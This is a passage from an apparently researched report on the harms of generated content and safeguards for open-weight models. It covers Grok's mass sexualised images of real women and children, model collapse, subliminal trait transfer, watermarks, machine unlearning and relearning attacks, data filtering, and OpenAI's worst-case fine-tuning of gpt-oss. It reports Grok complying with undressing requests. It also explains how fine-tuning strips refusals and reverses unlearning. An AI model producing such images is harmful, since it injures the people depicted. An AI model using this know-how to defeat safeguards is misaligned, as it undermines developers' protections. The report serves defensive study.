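According to The New York Times (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports a higher estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days and estimated that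 about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It did not examine the original photographs or users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed people who had not consented.

X could restrict Grok because the model runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can switch off the downloadable models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced further restrictions on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people.

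The restrictions had a large effect within days. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, reports that 53% of sampled Grok images showed people in minimal clothing in late December, compared with less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce abuse. But users could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and xAI's separate Grok Imagine service produced far more explicit material than the Grok account on X.

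To measure how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million of its public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these. A person checked each one and confirmed 1,526 cases, about 3% of the 50,041, in which a user had requested such an image and Grok had complied. In 57 of those cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. The 3% is not directly comparable with the 53% in December, because AI Forensics counted any image of someone in minimal clothing, whatever the user had requested.

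Many requests were for small changes, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent, so a filter that detects only requests to undress someone would miss them. About 42% of the confirmed cases involved removing clothing or exposing more skin, 54% involved a sexualised outfit, and some involved both. The Take It Down Act defines intimate pictures by nudity and sexual acts, so it might not give a woman edited into a bikini or a bunny suit the right to have the picture removed.

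Of the users who made the pictures, 170 did so more than once. They accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. Suspending repeat users could have prevented many of these cases, but another 669 users had only one case each. X could have stopped those cases only by blocking the request itself.

There is much less evidence about the removal of existing pictures. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. CCDH's estimates imply that the sample contained about 100 such images, so around 29 remained. If the sample was representative, X was still showing nearly 7,000 sexualised images of children a day after it announced the new restrictions. The finding does not distinguish between images that X took down and those that users deleted, and it does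 not cover copies saved elsewhere. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised images of famous women were still available on Grok.

X's risk assessment, which AI Forensics cites, lists StopNCII's hashes among the platform's protections. These hashes could not have stopped Grok's images at first, because a new image has not yet been added to any list. But X could have hashed every image as Grok generated it, then used the hashes to find later uploads of any that turned out to be abusive. A company that both generates images and runs the platform where they appear is unusually well placed to do this. It would still need to start hashing before the first image left its servers, and it would have no control over copies on other sites.

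### What platform figures leave out

A platform can report that it met nearly every removal deadline while most abusive pictures stay online. If victims report one picture in ten and the platform removes 95% of those within 48 hours, it has removed 9.5% of the pictures. Victims may not report a picture because they don't know it exists or don't want to send the platform their name and a link to it.

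The usual figures also measure removal time from when a platform receives a report. By this measure, X took 20 hours to remove the copyright-reported pictures in the audit, but it had displayed them for over two weeks. If someone uploads the same picture again, a platform may count a second successful removal, although the victim is no better off than before the first. Removal counts also do not show how many of the pictures were lawful. Knowing that number would settle much of the argument over the Take It Down Act.

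Outsiders struggle to fill these gaps. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research into such pictures. Fontana and colleagues collected their data through ten accounts they had created for the purpose. They could not retrieve the media from another 1,436 conversations, and could not tell whether users or X had removed it. If the missing media was abusive more often than the rest, the true rate was above 3%. Bengio and colleagues say there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such harms are.

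A better audit would post harmless test pictures in several places, report only some of them, and track the copies for months. It could then measure how often pictures reappear after removal, as well as how quickly they are removed, but it could not track copies shared in private groups or saved on phones.

### Generated text in training data

Most generated material harms no one in particular, so nobody asks for it to be removed. It stays on the web, where developers collect it to train new models.

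Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend on what counts as AI-written. Graphite, a marketing company, ran 65,000 English-language web articles from Common Crawl through a detector in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It found that by November 2024 about half of new articles were mostly AI-written, and that the share then levelled off. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, most often on text that a person has edited. Developers also discard much of what they collect, so neither figure measures the share of AI-written text in a training set.

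Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of replacing human writing with AI-generated text in training data. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated with each round, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

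Model collapse begins when models trained on other models' output lose rare material. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a model trained only on those documents won't learn about it, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output. Real models also make errors, which later models learn as if they were facts.

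The usual reply to warnings about model collapse is that nobody deletes the old data. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, the decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the data each round with adding new data to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. With accumulation, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. In experiments, models of text, images and molecules also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

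New text on the web mostly adds to older text rather than replacing it, so complete model collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep the older material. Models could still get worse at rare subjects if there is far more generated text than human writing about them. Publishers object to Common Crawl's unchanged files because they preserve old web pages, but this also makes the files useful as a record of the web before AI-written text became common. A developer that discards its own copy of these pages may later be unable to tell human writing from AI imitations.

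Generated data can also pass on a model's traits when its content looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Some harmful behaviour also passed through the numbers when the first model had instead learned to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

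Traits usually passed from one model to another only if both had started from the same weights. Training a model to imitate numbers generated by another moves its weights towards the other model's, which also affects its other behaviour if the two were nearly identical to begin with. The experiments used datasets from a single model, so they do not establish that traits spread through the ordinary mixture of text on the web. The danger is greater when developers deliberately fine-tune one version of a model on another's output. If they later withdraw the version that generated the data because of a harmful trait, the data could still pass that trait on, and reading it may not reveal the trait. Developers would need a record of which model produced each dataset.

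### Marks that show where content came from

Provenance marks, which identify content as AI-generated, could provide such a record. Some are metadata stored in the file, sometimes with a digital signature, that record which tool made it and when. A screenshot does not preserve this metadata. Others, called watermarks, are patterns in the content itself, so they can survive some copying and editing.

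*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a watermark for text. Each time the model chooses a word, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two parts and nudges the model towards one of them. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If the parts are equal, a 200-word passage without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A passage with 140 would almost certainly have come from the watermarked model.

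Software has to watermark text while the model is writing it, because the watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Adding one afterwards would mean changing the text, and copies already made would stay unmarked. Anyone who later wants to identify unmarked text has to use a detector, which can only guess from the style. A developer could instead keep hashes or copies of everything its model produces, but that record also has to start with the first output.

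Tse and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model can add watermarks and metadata on its servers, while people who download a model can run it without adding either. Developers can train a watermark into the weights, but users can weaken or remove it by fine-tuning. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a person made the content.

A watermark also does not protect the person in a picture. Grok posted its images from an account known to be a chatbot, often directly below the original photograph. Viewers hardly needed a label to know the images were fake, so a watermark would have made little difference to the women in them. It could, however, help a developer keep the pictures out of its next training set.

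## Experiments on removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer may find out only after training that its data contained something harmful, as users of LAION-5B did. Deleting the data at that point does not change the model, which no longer uses it.

The data's effect is also hard to remove from the weights. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which uses a random batch of examples and starts from the weights the previous step produced. An example used in step 1,000 therefore influences every later step. Nobody has an efficient way to calculate what the weights would have been without that example.

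### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally well have come from training without the deleted data. Let D be a dataset, d an extra example, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if:

U(A(D + d), d) has the same probability distribution as A(D)

The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The simplest way to satisfy it is to discard the model and train a new one on D. For a large model, this can cost about as much as the original training.

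Approximate unlearning requires only that the resulting model be close to one trained without the data. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof of how close, but nearly all of these are for simpler models, such as those that sort pictures into categories (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Developers of language models usually adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, with no guarantee about what information remains in the weights.

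### Retraining in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by splitting the N training examples into S equal groups, called shards, and training a separate sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on the answer. Each example affects only one sub-model, so deleting it means retraining on about N/S examples instead of N.

With a million examples and 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on about 50,000 examples, or 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when a developer processes several deletions together, because they usually fall in different shards. For K deletions, the expected share of the data is about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K:

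| Deletions processed together | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

The developer can save more time by feeding each shard to its sub-model in slices and storing a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy that had not seen the deleted example. For a single deletion, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster on average, but the copies take up a lot of storage.

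Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each sub-model saw too few examples of each category. In a different image test with ten shards, they started every sub-model from a model already trained on public data, which cut the drop in accuracy to less than one point. However, the guarantee then does not cover the public data.

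Sharded training is harder to use with large language models. A sub-model trained on a twentieth of the text would contain much less knowledge than a model trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all 20 sub-models to produce each answer. The developer also has to choose the method before training. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, which nobody can convert to sharded training because it has already been trained.

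Harmful material is also rarely confined to one shard. If the 2,236 suspect links in LAION-5B were spread at random over 1,000 shards, about 89% of the shards would contain at least one, and removing the links would take nearly as much computation as full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted into a few small shards. That would help only with categories of data the developer already has doubts about.

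### Adjusting the weights

Most research on language models therefore uses approximate methods. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that represent the main approaches.

Gradient difference trains the model to predict the retain set better and the forget set worse, by minimising the error on the first minus the error on the second. Entropy maximisation trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability when it reads text from the forget set, which makes its answers uninformative. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the numbers the model computes between reading a text and answering. It pushes these numbers in a random direction for the forget set and holds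 them steady for the retain set.

All three methods can make a model fail questions about the forget set, but wrong answers don't show whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them to try to recover the knowledge.

### The relearning test

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They used sets of independent facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, so that knowing some would not help the model guess the rest. After unlearning all the facts in a set, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and asked about the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so any it recovered must still have been in the weights.

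Their standard for complete removal is strict. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but a model that has fully unlearned the date should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation, as if the date had been 1949. In notation, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

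Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and no method came close to removing the knowledge. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on huge amounts of text, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero on multiple-choice questions. For example, if the original model scores 64% on questions with four options, guessing gives 39%, which is still far below 88%.

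Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the dates it had supposedly forgotten.

Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning. When invented birthdays were unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods had apparently removed nearly everything. Recently added facts may be less deeply embedded in the model and easier to remove. Many other studies test unlearning on invented facts, so this possibility matters when interpreting their results.

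*Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports a method that matched a model retrained without certain fictional facts, even when testers asked for the facts repeatedly. This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining, and repeated questioning is a weaker test than training the model further. Other methods fail even on fictional facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) had models unlearn fictional facts in one language and then questioned them in others. They recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge from a Qwen model and 90% from a Gemma model by shifting the models' internal numbers in a single direction, without further training.

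Passing the relearning test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also works only for facts that can be learned independently. A skill such as programming cannot easily be divided into parts where learning one does not help with learning the others.

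### Stronger methods in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an explanation for why removed knowledge returns so easily. The numbers a model computes internally vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along these shared directions. Retraining on related facts often reverses more than 90% of that change, which restores the other facts too. Xiao and colleagues' method instead changes the model along the many minor directions. Retraining on a sample of the facts barely reverses these changes.

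They repeated Deeb and Roger's test on a later version of the same Llama model. The table compares RMU with the best-performing combination of methods that included their own. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and general knowledge is the score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
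| After RMU | 26.7 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| After RMU and retraining | 49.8 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| After the combination | 22.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| After the combination and retraining | 26.4 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| General knowledge after RMU (originally 65.1) | 45.5 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| General knowledge after the combination | 64.5 | 64.7 | 63.8 |

The biology and cybersecurity questions come from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. With the combination of methods, retraining raised the biology score only to about the level of guessing, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. This is a large improvement on the 2024 results, much of which came from an earlier technique in the combination that also avoids the shared directions. The biology score after retraining was 29.7 without Xiao and colleagues' addition and 26.4 with it, a difference that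 may be due to chance. The addition lowered the cybersecurity score more, from 37.2 to 31.6.

Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and did not test whether clever prompts could extract the knowledge. They also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and other experiments in 2026 found that results can depend heavily on how the tester asks.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduced a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. It had mostly learned to refuse, so someone who could narrow a problem down to a few options could still use it to pick the right one.

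In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for a method that a developer of open models could apply after a test revealed a dangerous ability. The method had to remove that ability, survive fine-tuning and leave neighbouring abilities intact. They used harmless stand-ins, such as geography and programming, in models with up to 8 billion weights. None of the methods they tested met all three conditions.

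In one experiment, two models refused all 159 questions about geography. When given options that included the right answer, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. The small model that suggested the options did about as well alone, which makes the result less striking. The clearest case was a set of models treated with RMU, which had become much worse at completing sentences with the right fact but still identified it every time through yes-or-no questions. All of these models had also lost more of their other abilities than Proud and Fram allowed.

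Proud and Fram also tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl without damaging its ability in Python and Bash, two related languages. When they changed every layer, the model's success rate in Perl fell from 45% to 11% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at a chosen point. Changing a single layer was easier to control, and all five attempts removed the target amount of Perl without much damage elsewhere. But each of the five models regained at least half of its lost ability after training on eight examples.

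These tests focused on RMU and other older methods, so they do not refute Xiao and colleagues' results. Unlike the relearning test, they do cover a skill. *RepSelect* (2026) found similar results for a harmful tendency, encouraging cruelty to animals. Several methods seemed to have removed it, but a single pass of retraining almost completely restored it.

Training software stores each weight with high precision, but developers usually publish a rounded version to save space. Proud and Fram found that this rounding can erase gentle unlearning, because changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight may disappear. In early runs, the unlearning effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the rounded copies than in the original models. A developer that tests the model before rounding it may therefore publish a version with more of the dangerous knowledge than the test indicated.

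A model can also infer removed knowledge from facts it still has. Suppose that a model unlearns that Anna is Ben's grandmother but still knows that Anna is Clara's mother and that Clara is Ben's mother. It can work out the missing fact from the other two. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that current methods often fail to prevent such inferences, and that knowledge is sometimes easier to recover through several steps of reasoning than by asking directly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding all the ways to infer a fact and deleting the smallest set of supporting facts that blocks them. In the example, the model would also lose one of the two facts about Clara, which nobody had asked it to forget. With dangerous knowledge, the supporting facts may be ordinary biology or chemistry that students and doctors need.

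### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee and colleagues tried abandoning the old weights instead. They first tested what would happen if unlearning changed a model's behaviour perfectly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the ideal, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the ideal one until their outputs were practically identical and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the ideal model learned it.

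They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the ideal one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. So two models can give the same answers but differ greatly in how easily someone can restore a lost ability, depending on the weights they started from. This fits the finding by Cloud and colleagues that hidden traits usually pass between models only if both started from the same weights.

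In practice, a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary method, such as gradient difference, and then used distillation to train a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs. The fresh model learned to behave the same way but did not inherit the knowledge that remained in the old weights. In some cases it was nearly as resistant to relearning as a model trained without the unwanted data. The result depended on how well the first step worked. In a similar experiment meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep, and distillation worked less well.

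Training a fresh model from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage. If α is 0, the old weights remain and so does the hidden ability. As α approaches 1, little of the old model survives, and the repair takes longer. (The researchers also scaled the noise by a second factor, which mattered less.)

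At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing. If full retraining cost $50 million, this method would cost $30 million to $40 million. The developer would also need to label only 0.01% of the training data as harmful or harmless, because the suppressed model guides the rest of the process. For a model trained on trillions of words, the reduction in labelling may save more than the reduction in computing. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

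Those results come from models with 100 million weights and from abilities that are easy to separate. In a model with 2 billion weights, the method again made relearning harder on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but general knowledge fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Testing this would require a longer run.

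### Removal, suppression and misuse

Even removing the data completely might not achieve what people want. Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers different aims that need different methods, including removing the influence of particular training data from the weights and suppressing particular outputs. People also hope that doing either will prevent misuse, but misuse depends on what someone does with an output after receiving it.

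Removing data does not reliably stop a model from producing unwanted outputs, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him, because he appears in people's own photographs in the data. A developer could delete those photographs, but would then have to decide whether to delete pictures of toys, costumes and other cartoon mice. Users can also supply the missing information in a request.

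If a law or court requires a developer to remove someone's records from a model, training the model not to mention them may not be enough, because the weights could still contain them. Bogen and colleagues think removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, for illegal material such as child sexual abuse images.

Removing or suppressing a model's knowledge does not control how people use harmless-looking answers. An attacker can use a model's explanation of how to fix a security flaw to find the flaw. A developer who wanted to prevent this by unlearning would have to remove knowledge that defenders need. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can still be useful but doubt it will ever guarantee full compliance with the law.

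The 91.4% fall in compliance with hazardous requests is evidence of suppression, which protects a hosted model much better than an open-weight one. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that researchers had recently reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

### Copies the developer no longer holds

All these methods change only the weights that the developer still holds. Unlearning can remove knowledge from a future release, but even a perfect method would not affect the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded.

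Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model works only where other developers choose to adopt it. A company that uses the model for customer service might well switch, but someone who wants the dangerous knowledge has every reason to keep the old version. People who have built on the old weights may also resist, because the fix does not reach models they have already fine-tuned. Distillation into a fresh model makes switching harder still, since add-ons made for the old weights would not work properly with the new ones. The hundreds of Stable Diffusion 1.5 derivatives on Civitai would have given many harmless users a reason to stay with the original.

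Unlearning is therefore most useful before release, when no one but the developer has a copy of the weights. The developer also has to apply it to every stored copy, since a thief could take the original weights instead of the cleaned ones.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 67 million and 9 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion and the largest open models have far more. There is some evidence that unlearning becomes less durable as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that RMU became easier to reverse as size increased, and that this happened faster than it did for filtering the material out of the training data. In the largest model, restoring medical knowledge after RMU took one thirteenth as much text as after the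 most precise kind of filtering. RMU is one of the methods that Xiao and colleagues improved on, so newer methods may not follow the same trend.

Many large models, including gpt-oss-120b, also have a different structure. They are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that unlearning in a single expert is not enough. *RepSelect* succeeded on one small mixture-of-experts model, but few other studies have tried unlearning on this kind of model. Larger models are also better at reasoning, which may make it easier for them to reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones.

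It is also uncertain how closely the stand-ins resemble dangerous knowledge. Korean is easy to tell apart from English, and the dates of historical events have little to do with each other. Knowledge of how a virus spreads, by contrast, is useful both for making a vaccine and for planning an attack. The Perl experiments suggest that such overlap makes removal harder, since attempts to remove one programming language often damaged another before reaching their target.

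Proud and Fram point out that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery take a lot of computing power. A result measured in training steps on a model with 8 billion weights does not show how much computing power recovery would take on one with 120 billion, so a developer that wants to rely on unlearning has to run the test on the model it intends to publish. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

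## Experiments on safeguards that stay in public weights

Unlearning is one of several safeguards a developer can build into the weights before publishing them. The developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to make the model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. The software and staff around a hosted model provide further protection, but most of it stops working once anyone can download the weights.

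### Which protections survive publication

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes protections inside the model from software around it and from procedures such as checking who the users are. Publication affects them differently:

| Protection | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Users no longer need an account |
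| Monitoring | The developer no longer sees what people ask |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | The developer can supply them, but users can leave them out |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | It stays in the weights until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Tamper-resistant training | It stays in the weights and should make harmful fine-tuning more expensive |
| Filtered training data | The model still lacks the material unless someone adds it |

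Filters that users can switch off still prevent accidents, stop people with little technical skill, and save work for companies that build products on the model. But refusals offer little protection against anyone willing to fine-tune the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model give harmful answers.

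### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns hazardous biology is harder to misuse than one that learns it and then has it suppressed. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

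The filter had two stages:

1. Another language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
2. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and rejected those it judged hazardous.

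Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model, because the word search had already cleared most of the text. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main training set they dropped everything the word search flagged. In the smaller set for the final stage of training, the word search alone removed 9.4% of documents and both stages together removed 5.0%, so the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

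O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, although circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles the numbers a model computes internally when it reads hazardous text. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

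When the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly defeated circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

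Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. They also interpret O'Brien and colleagues' result less favourably, treating roughly 10,000 steps as the number needed to restore the knowledge.

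An attacker may find suitable text harder to get than computing power. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Assembling the dangerous material itself would probably take more expertise. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

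### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the relevant text.

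Search tools can supply such text automatically. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is most convincing when the answer is a single fact in a single paper. A model might add more by combining many papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test comparing models with and without knowledge of a field on such complex tasks.

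The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could filter the model and then give trusted researchers access to a database of the missing material. But if the weights are public, anyone can attach their own database.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping it would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and often increased the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology text helped the models guess the answers.

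### The filter on gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, with much less apparent effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but had not had its biology data cut in this way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

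Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details. One likely reason the results differ is that O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every hazardous document, while halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. If 40 documents explain a technique, a model trained on 20 of them will probably still learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different data, whereas OpenAI compared two different products. Some other advantage of gpt-oss could therefore have hidden a modest effect of the filtering. OpenAI's tests also included troubleshooting laboratory work, which relies on reasoning as well as recall. In addition, gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a more capable model may learn more from whatever a filter misses.

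The evidence on model size so far suggests the opposite. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but warned that the trend could reverse in models able to learn a dangerous skill from a few examples. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right, because the company has not published how much text its filters removed.

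Wallace and colleagues concluded that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. But this would be because the model already had most of the knowledge, so the filter would not have provided any protection.

Casper and colleagues note that a developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and may then have to start again. Developers therefore have to plan filtering before training, months before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. Training small models with and without the filter first would give some warning, but the results might not hold for the full-sized model.

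### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train an equivalent model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

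They first trained away the model's refusals, with little loss of ability. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared the results with three kinds of baseline:

- OpenAI's hosted model o3, in a version without refusals for the biology tests
- three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking
- human experts, on some of the biology tests

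OpenAI chose o3 because it had already judged the model to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

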